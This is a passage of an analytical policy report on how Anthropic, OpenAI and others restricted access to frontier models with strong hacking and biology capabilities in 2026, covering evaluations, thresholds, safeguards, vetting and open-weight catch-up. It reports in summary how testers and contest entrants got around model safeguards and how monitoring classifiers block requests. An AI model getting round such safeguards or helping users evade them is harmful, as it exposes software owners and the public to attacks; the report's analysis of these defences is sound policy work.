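Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the hidden reports so that readers could later confirm nobody had altered them. They also said that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning. This matters a great deal to the case for restricting access because it suggests the model could turn novices into attackers, but it is an anecdote, and they gave no count of attempts or failures.

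The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provides independent evidence of the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Outside testers had told Anthropic much the same before the release.

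No public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview in April, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), so Anthropic had to decide on access without a good public measure of the model's ability. Two harder benchmarks followed within weeks. One uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run any code it chose on 21 of them, while no other model tested in the same setup did so on any. On the other benchmark, which has 898 tasks, it succeeded through the intended flaw on 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, after gathering about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also called the model a major advance in exploit development. The evidence for a large jump in capability is strong, but there is much less evidence about how much harm a general release would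 have done.

### A decision outside the scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It covered cyber capabilities separately.

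A developer can consider a model's catastrophic risk low and still refuse to sell it, because the policy is concerned with the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of break-ins at hospitals and small firms could do enormous damage without being nearly that severe.

Anthropic relied on a comparison with Opus 4.6 and a forecast from Carlini and colleagues. They expected AI to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but thought attackers could gain in the short term if developers released models carelessly. A limited release would give defenders time to fix the most important software first. The argument is sensible, but another company couldn't easily apply it to its own model, because Anthropic didn't specify a threshold for how large a jump in capability justifies restricting access or how much software defenders must fix before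 a general release.

A threshold written a year earlier might not have worked any better. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic ran from Cybench, an older public test, in every trial, so a limit based on that test could not have distinguished a strong model from an exceptional one. Results for a single model can also change. In April the UK institute found that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. By June it had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A rule restricting any model that could complete that attack would not have applied to Mythos Preview in April but would have by June.

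### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released its first Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so Anthropic's decision to sell one to everyone and restrict access to the other depended on whether it could block the dangerous uses, not on a difference in underlying capability.

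The Frontier Compliance Framework includes a published scale for cyber capability. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to carry out large operations. A Tier 2 model can conduct operations entirely on its own, develop novel attacks and adapt to keep its foothold in a target. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but still added blocks to the public version because the model had performed so strongly.

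Mythos 5's placement is debatable because it seems to have met only part of the description of Tier 2. It produced working Firefox exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model until then. It also took complete control of 13 fully patched open-source programs through flaws it had found itself, which seems to go beyond known techniques. But no model the UK institute had tested, including Mythos 5, could finish a simulated attack on a company network with basic protections such as antivirus software, even though nobody was defending the network.

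In Fable 5, a monitoring program checks the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious ones to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. When a request is blocked in the consumer apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the V8 benchmark, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives people no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. In practice, Anthropic limited the public to the level of cyberattack capability it already sold in Opus 4.8.

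The safety of the general release therefore depended on how hard the blocks were to defeat. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though this was not a stated condition of release. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get around similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found two workarounds for particular tasks but none that worked on everything. The UK institute's testers had more success with Fable 5 itself, getting answers to single questions about hacking within hours. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. They had not reliably completed a long attack, and they were still testing when Fable 5 went on sale.

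By November, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had outscored Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that only vetted organisations could use, on a benchmark that tests whether models can rediscover known vulnerabilities. The product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off and 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic kept the safeguards on Opus 5.5 and let security teams apply for its advanced cyber capabilities, so the restriction now depended more on what customers wanted to do than on which model they used.

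### OpenAI's more permissive models

OpenAI had an explicit rating for cyber capability, but the rating didn't determine who could use a model. The company rated GPT-5.4 "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's scaling policy, and sold it to the public with safeguards. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders. OpenAI had trained this version to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled software without its source code, and it limited access because the model was more permissive.

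The same was true of the next version, in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for it. With vetted access, GPT-5.5 wrote a demonstration for a test machine but declined to try it on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for a live target. OpenAI said it did not intend this model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every cyber test.

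Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It argued that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold", because people can get more out of existing models by giving them more computing power. This is a good reason to introduce safeguards early, but it leaves open how capable an ordinary model would have to be before OpenAI withheld it from the public.

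OpenAI made a similar choice in biology. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a specialised model on 16 April, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access since September. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, June 2026) rates that version High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. GPT-5.5 has the same rating, and OpenAI distributes it far more widely.

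The difference was again in which requests the model would answer. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions unless they were malicious, and did not install automatic blocking, so vetting became the main safeguard. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer, even did better than the restricted model on tests of two dangerous skills, virology and the creation of biological threats. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for these.

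### How developers test biological uplift

Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do. Testers measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the model and comparing the results. No company can ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so the trials stop at written plans or use safer tasks that need similar skills.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risks. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

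To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The scoring included 18 errors, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 for the ten people using Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete procedure, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider fewer than 1.8 errors notable.

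The trial shows uplift for trained biologists, but it is weaker evidence about the people described in CB-1, who have much less training. A novice might gain more from the model because it fills more gaps, or less because a novice is worse at spotting its mistakes. Results from small groups are also erratic. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. Someone with a perfect procedure would also still have to carry it out in a laboratory, which is difficult even for experts.

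Automated tests are easier to repeat, but their cut-offs have problems too. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos Preview scored 0.574, far above the experts' average of 0.221. On a long task about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81, just over the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 0.77 on the same task because it wrote shorter answers that left out small steps that earned credit. Anthropic did not think the newer model was any less dangerous, yet a binding limit of 0.80 would have applied only to Mythos Preview.

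Anthropic therefore applied the CB-1 safeguards to both models as a precaution, although it found it hard to be confident that either had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included real-time monitoring and controls on who could get exemptions. Anthropic said it would assume that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capability unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, which seems right when the tests are this uncertain and the possible harm is so large. But it also means that no particular test score triggered the safeguards.

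The evidence on CB-2 was closer. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models. It asked each pair to use Mythos 5 to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one, which suggests that the model could replace scarce expertise on at least some tasks. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But there were only six teams, and the time saved is an estimate because none of them worked without the model.

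In a separate trial, five teams drew up scenarios for a biological catastrophe, and every scenario had critical gaps. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold but hadn't crossed it, mainly because the model produced few original ideas and often failed to challenge bad ones. Anthropic still blocked advanced biology research in Fable 5 and set up vetted access for scientists who needed it.

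The wording of CB-2 had also changed since April, when it covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. Anthropic acknowledged then that, read literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, CB-2 covered only models that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of making a novel weapon, which would seem to meet the April wording. The company had announced the likely revision two months before the release, so it probably didn't change the wording just to let Mythos 5 pass. Still, the change would have affected anyone who had planned around the published threshold.

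Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. In April, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, which shows how much danger AI has added in total. A regulator interested in marginal risk would compare the same model with what people could already use in 2026, and might find very little uplift.

OpenAI has tried to set numerical limits for narrower skills. In one test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, and OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level of concern because errors compound. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if each step works half the time, but about a third of the time if each step works 80% of the time. In another test, OpenAI set the limit at beating a free DNA-design program 80% of the time, and the model fell well short. These limits are clear and repeatable, but OpenAI says the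 50% figure follows from a hypothesis about when success rates become dangerous, and nobody can check it against real attempts to make a weapon.

### Restricting a discovery

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages, payments and passwords. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. According to a New York Times report summarised by Digg (2026), the National Security Agency, the US intelligence agency responsible for codes, asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had limited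 access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Vetting customers offers little protection once a discovery gets out, because people can use it without the model that found it. Secrecy also leaves organisations that rely on a weak method unaware that they should replace it. Anthropic promised to publish details of the software bugs found by Mythos Preview within 135 days of telling the people responsible for the software. Replacing a widely used form of encryption could take much longer.

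The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If another group is likely to find the same weakness, a pause delays the work on replacements without keeping the weakness secret for long. The best argument for a pause is that the next discovery might be much more dangerous than the last and the companies may be unable to keep it secret. Outsiders can't easily judge how likely that is while the findings remain restricted.

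The companies' published thresholds led mainly to safeguards on models that the public could still use. Decisions to reserve a model, a function or a finding for selected people were made case by case, as the table shows. The table leaves out the US government's classified threshold.

| Domain and case | Main evidence | Stated threshold | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: Mythos Preview | 181 Firefox exploits, and full control of ten patched programs | None applied; case-by-case judgement | Selected partners, for defensive work only |
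| Cyber: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Working Firefox exploits in 88.4% of trials without safeguards | Tier 2, judged not reached; extra limits by judgement | Blocks for the public, lifted for vetted partners |
| Cyber: GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer refusals than the public model | High, which the public GPT-5.4 also reached; vetting by judgement | Vetted defenders only |
| Biology: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Expert ratings, uplift trials and the crop exercise | CB-1, assumed reached; CB-2, judged not reached | Blocks for the public, with vetted access for some scientists |
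| Biology: GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Strong biology results and fewer refusals | High, which the public GPT-5.5 also reached; vetting by judgement | Approved organisations only |
| Cryptography: December findings | Weaknesses reported to the US government | Case-by-case judgement | Restricted findings and added safeguards |

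## When is a restriction worth its cost, and when should it end?

A test score shows what a model can do, but not how much harm a restriction would prevent. Suppose a model can turn most browser flaws into working attacks. If criminals can already download another model that does the same, restricting this one prevents little harm. If they can't, a restriction could prevent a lot of harm, but filters on a public version might prevent nearly as much.

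The decision also depends on how a restriction affects honest users. Selected defenders get time to repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool, but everyone else goes without the model. A small hospital, for example, can't use it to check its own systems. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few frontier companies for tools that are affordable, accessible and auditable.

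### A worked example

A simple formula can put these considerations on one scale. Let the net value of a restriction in a given month be

$$V = L(1-a)(1-e) + D - B$$

Here $L$ is the harm a perfect limit would prevent if attackers had no other model, and $a$ is the share of that harm they could already do with other models, so $L(1-a)$ is the marginal risk. The term $e$ is the share lost to leaks, including misuse by customers who passed vetting. $D$ is what defenders gain from their head start, and $B$ is the benefit lost by everyone kept out.

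The numbers in this example are invented. If $L=100$, $e=0.2$, $D=10$, $B=40$ and $a=0.2$, the restriction is worth 34 units a month. Each 0.1 increase in $a$ lowers that value by 8 units, so it reaches zero at $a=0.625$. The restriction still prevents 30 units of harm a month at that point, but those 30 units plus the defenders' gain of 10 equal the 40 units that other people lose.

Even if a restriction has a positive value, another option might be worth more. In the last row of the table, general release with safeguards counts as a restriction that lets more misuse through but burdens honest users very little.

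| Invented case | $a$ | $e$ | $D$ | $B$ | Monthly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access, few alternatives | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 34 |
| Vetted access, many alternatives | 0.625 | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| General release with safeguards | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 43 |

With these numbers, general release is the better choice, even though its safeguards let through twice as large a share of the harm as vetting does and defenders get no head start. The safeguards could fail to stop about half the harm before vetted access became better. Vetted access would also be better for a model whose misuse was much more damaging, because even the small share of harm that got past the safeguards would outweigh the large gain in convenience.

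The formula uses averages, so it handles rare catastrophes badly. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50,000 units counts the same as a certain loss of 50, though a society might reasonably give up far more to avoid the first. The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. A loss of 40 units could be a slight inconvenience to millions of people or the ruin of a few small security firms, and whole countries may be among those denied access. The terms also affect one another, because customers who are denied access may put their money and effort into alternatives, which raises $a$.

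### How quickly other models catch up

Nobody can measure $L$ with any confidence, but researchers can learn something about $a$ by giving different models the same task. Open-weight models matter most in this comparison because nobody can withdraw them.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, was released in June and did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. A long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro,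 a weaker open model.

In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the lag depends heavily on the skill. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, which no model had done before April, in one of ten attempts. But it fully exploited none of the 41 flaws in the V8 browser test, while the best models exploited 20 on average.

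Moonshot's next model did much better on networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the new model, whose weights Moonshot published in November, had matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted customers in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack cost about $42, and Kimi K3.1 Pro never refused. The networks had no active defenders, and neither model could complete the hardest one. Two newer OpenAI models had already done so, which fits AISI's view that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held as both have improved.

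About seven months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of an open model as good at attacking networks as its successor. It is less clear whether open models have caught up at writing exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most in April. Moonshot deliberately weakened this skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security material from the training data. On the company's own test, this reduced the success rate from 90.5% to 81.0%. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is still high for a model that anyone can download. AISI and CAISI used a different test, so the 81% doesn't show how Kimi K3.1 Pro compares with Mythos 5.

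In the invented example, suppose $a$ rises steadily from 0.2 to 1 over a lag of four to seven months. The restriction would stop being worthwhile after roughly two to four months, well before an open model fully caught up. In practice $a$ would probably rise more slowly, because not every criminal could make full use of an open model with the same test scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has around three trillion parameters, and few people own the hardware to run it.

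These estimates can't be applied to biology, because AISI tested only cyber capabilities and warns against drawing conclusions about others. Older estimates that cover more kinds of task span a wide range. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI finding that open models trailed by five to 22 months, depending on the task. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a biology model would need a direct comparison, ideally one that measured how much each model helps people carry out laboratory work. If they assumed the lag was the same as in cyber, they might lift a restriction before any open model came close to matching the restricted one.

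### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Some security companies argued that $a$ was already high when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The AI security company AISLE gave eight small or cheap models code containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight found it. The 27-year-old OpenBSD bug was much harder. One open model worked out the whole problem and another got most of the way, but a third called the code robust. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* made a similar case and concluded that defenders should prepare for attackers who already have these capabilities.

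But AISLE had shown the models the right piece of code. For the OpenBSD bug, it also asked them to consider how certain comparisons behave when a counter wraps around, which is central to the bug. Pesoli and colleagues argue that recognising a known flaw is a poor measure of discovery, because most of the work is finding the right part of a large program without help.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this by giving five models the whole file, which is closer to how Anthropic had used Mythos Preview. Three were leading closed models, and Semgrep calls the other two open-source. Each model had eight attempts at each of the two flaws, and none gave a fully correct account of either. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two attempts. It did so in all eight when Semgrep showed it only the faulty function.

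False alarms are another problem. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one correctly reported every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a flaw every time. If a model flags all 10,000 functions in a program as dangerous, it will include the one that is, but someone still has to check the other 9,999.

AISLE's best reply is that ordinary software can narrow the search before a model looks at the code. The company later built a system that rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with a small OpenAI model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, notes that AISLE did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD bug. AISLE also says its system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. AISLE has an interest in this result because it sells the system, but finding new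 flaws is much better evidence than rediscovering known ones.

Mythos Preview wasn't the best tool for every job either. It found a single, minor vulnerability in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, though cURL is unusually well checked. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested models on finding a common web flaw that lets users open other people's records. Mythos came 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model beat it at $4.29 a run. The ranking is only rough, because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others.

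Evidence from spring 2026 suggests that other models could already do much of the work of finding flaws, at least inside a well-designed system, but much less of the work of exploiting them. AISLE asked its models to describe attacks but not to build them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that GPT-5.5, which was on sale to the public, fully exploited only one or two flaws on the V8 test, far fewer than Mythos. This favours a narrower restriction than Anthropic's, one that lets most people use the model to look for flaws but limits who can use it to write exploits.

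### How fast can defenders use a head start?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to give defenders time to repair important software, but six weeks after the announcement they had fixed few of the flaws the model had found. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, by 22 May the model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. The software's maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 of the flaws, about 6%.

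At that pace, the flaws already reported would take almost two more years to fix. This projection is crude, because fixes come some time after reports and the pace may have picked up. But open-weight models lag by only months. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the findings, which a longer restriction doesn't solve by itself.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shows what a well-staffed organisation can do. Pesoli and colleagues report that it fixed 423 security bugs in April, including 271 that Mythos had found and that were fixed for Firefox 150. Mozilla already had automated testing, a way to remove duplicate reports, and staff to review and release repairs. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who have to reproduce each problem, work out which versions it affects and make sure the repair doesn't break anything else. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in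 credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can help with drafting repairs, but they don't pay volunteers to check the repairs.

Users then have to install the repair. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count by the security company VulnCheck of 884 vulnerabilities that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. In about 29% of cases, attacks began on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. In the rest, the first known attack came later, when users could at least have known about the danger.

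Slow repairs are a reason to restrict access for longer only while the restriction keeps the capability away from attackers. Once a comparable open model appears, attackers can use that, while defenders outside the programme may still lack the better, restricted model. The head start is therefore most useful in the first months, and to organisations that can act on it quickly. A developer could gain more by admitting more maintainers and paying for reviewers during those months than by keeping the same small group of partners for longer.

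### Conditions for lifting a restriction

Developers have mostly relied on safeguards, as Anthropic did before it released Fable 5 to the public. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, US officials accepted Fable 5 only after Anthropic had explained and demonstrated how its filters worked and where they fell short. Making release depend on safeguards lets most people use the model while some functions stay restricted, and testers can check the safeguards by trying to break them. But without a published pass mark, others couldn't tell in advance when the restriction would end.

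For open weights, which filters can't protect, Özcan and colleagues would require credible evidence that the risks can be contained. For dangerous skills, this probably means showing that the model lacks them and that retraining can't cheaply restore them. Moonshot's results show how difficult that is, since removing the security data cut the model's success rate by only about a tenth.

Developers have also compared a new model with what people can already use, as Anthropic did when it measured Fable 5 against Opus 4.8. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. Maier explains that Moonshot was following a general rule that its open weights should not extend the frontier of cyber capability. Moonshot says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three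 months.

Moonshot's rule is simple, but it treats two very different kinds of availability as equal. A public closed model comes with filters and monitoring, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted every attack AISI asked for. In November, Moonshot released a model whose ability to attack networks was comparable to that of a model Anthropic had offered only to vetted customers. A better rule would compare an open model with what the public can get other models to do, including by evading their safeguards.

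Anthropic didn't make the general release of Mythos-class models depend on a repair target, although one would follow naturally from its argument about defenders. A target could require that users have installed repairs for 90% of the serious flaws reported in a list of critical programs. But a few slow projects could keep everyone else waiting, perhaps long after attackers had an alternative. The target would also have to cover a fixed list of flaws, because scanning a program once doesn't find everything, as AISLE's further finds in FreeBSD suggest.

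Anthropic did not set an expiry date for the limits on Mythos Preview. According to RUSI, it widened access in phases instead, and Leicht says the US government stopped one attempt to expand the programme. The government's own review of new models is limited to four weeks, but Leicht expects officials to find ways to prolong it. With a fixed expiry date, however, the limits could end too early, while the model is still uniquely dangerous.

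As a compromise, the restriction could lapse after a set period unless the developer can justify renewing it. For a cyber model, AISI's estimates suggest a first period of about four months. To renew it, the developer would have to show that no comparable model was freely available, that safeguards were still inadequate, and that defenders were using the extra time to make repairs.

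## How are customers vetted, and how does vetting fail?

A vetted release only works if the developer can tell trustworthy customers from dangerous ones. In the formula for a restriction's value, approved customers who misuse the model add to $e$, the share of protection lost to leaks, and honest applicants who don't get in add to $B$, the benefit lost. Stricter checks usually reduce $e$ and increase $B$.

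### Who got in during 2026

Anthropic drew up the first list itself. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 partners in early April, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of countries friendly to the United States, including Japan, India and Germany. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the same newspaper's report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

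Anthropic said the partners were alike in that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion identifies organisations that need the model, but doesn't test whether they can be trusted with it. Partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement didn't list. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how it had applied the criterion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for a place.

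Customers can apply to Anthropic's other scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*. Until October, it only loosened the safeguards on the company's less restricted models. It now covers Mythos models too, in three access tiers. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

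In April, a Mythos model was available to about 50 hand-picked organisations. By October, an independent bug hunter with a paid account could apply for access to one and might get an answer within two days. Both count as vetted access, but they offer very different protection.

OpenAI planned for large numbers of customers much earlier. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks for individuals, and expanded it in April. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue makes some general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Red, normally for organisations only, adds specialised cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval.

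| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Organisations; individuals in the lowest tier only | Organisations; individuals normally in the lower tier only |
| Size | About 50 in April, about 200 in June | No count in the programme's rules | Plan in April for thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
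| Public criteria | Catastrophic effects of an attack, plus unlisted security requirements | Detailed lists of evidence for the higher tiers | General factors, including identity, risk and intended use |
| After a refusal | No procedure in the June announcement | Reapply after seven days | Sometimes another attempt; support staff can't override the result |

OpenAI said in April that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. But one factor it now weighs is an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which leaves a great deal to the company's judgement. Anthropic's listed requirements are easier to prepare for, though meeting them doesn't guarantee approval either.

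### What an applicant has to show

Both companies begin by checking identity. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may compare an applicant's details with business or tax records, and it lets each person verify only one account or organisation. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* calls these know-your-customer checks, the term banks use for their checks against money laundering. Such identity checks can establish that an applicant is a real person or a registered company, but they reveal little about what the applicant intends to do.

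Applicants must describe their work, and at the higher tiers they must prove that they already do it. A company's in-house attack team can qualify for Red Team Access with documents such as a recognised security certificate for the company and professional qualifications for its testers. It must also confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year.

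OpenAI also relies on contracts. Under its participant terms, providing false information is a material breach, and customers must report suspected misuse. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. This clause should deter an established bank more than a criminal with a shell company, who has much less to lose.

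Applicants also have to secure their own systems. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December the tier will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's console can enforce the rule on keys, but Anthropic relies much more on the applicant's word for background checks.

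OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key for signing in. Finally, both programmes require consent to some form of monitoring.

### Vetting a person, an organisation or a project

If a developer vets a person, it knows whom to hold responsible, but it may know nothing about what that person will use the model for. A respected researcher could use it to test a system without the owner's consent. Checking individuals also takes more work for a large employer with frequent staff changes.

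Vetting an organisation is quicker than vetting each person in it, and lets the developer draw on the employer's own controls. But one approval can cover people the developer has never checked. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, whether or not they do security work. At the higher tiers, administrators can add only people from the team named in the application, up to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access.

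Approving each project separately gives the developer the best view of what the model will be used for. Anthropic requires this for every service or product that uses the model for customers, and aims to decide in about a week. That would often be too slow for a customer's internal work. A hospital under attack, for example, can't wait a week for permission to analyse the malware on its machines. Project approval also depends on the customer describing the project honestly, and somebody still has to check that the work stays within that description.

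A combination seems better than any one of these. The developer could check the organisation once, have it name the people who will use the model, and review individual projects only where the work is unusually dangerous. Specialized Access comes closest to this, since applicants must specify which activities they can't carry out at the tier below.

### What medical researchers do differently

Researchers who study sensitive health records already work under a stricter version of vetted access. In a trusted research environment, an approved researcher sends code to run on a secure system that holds the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for the most dangerous data about viruses, citing existing systems such as OpenSAFELY in England as evidence that it can operate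 at scale.

These environments typically follow the Five Safes, which cover people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The AI programmes have equivalents for the first four. They check who the users are, what they plan to do, which models they need and how secure their systems are. They do much less to control outputs. A vetted penetration tester who asks for a working exploit receives it directly and can then copy it anywhere.

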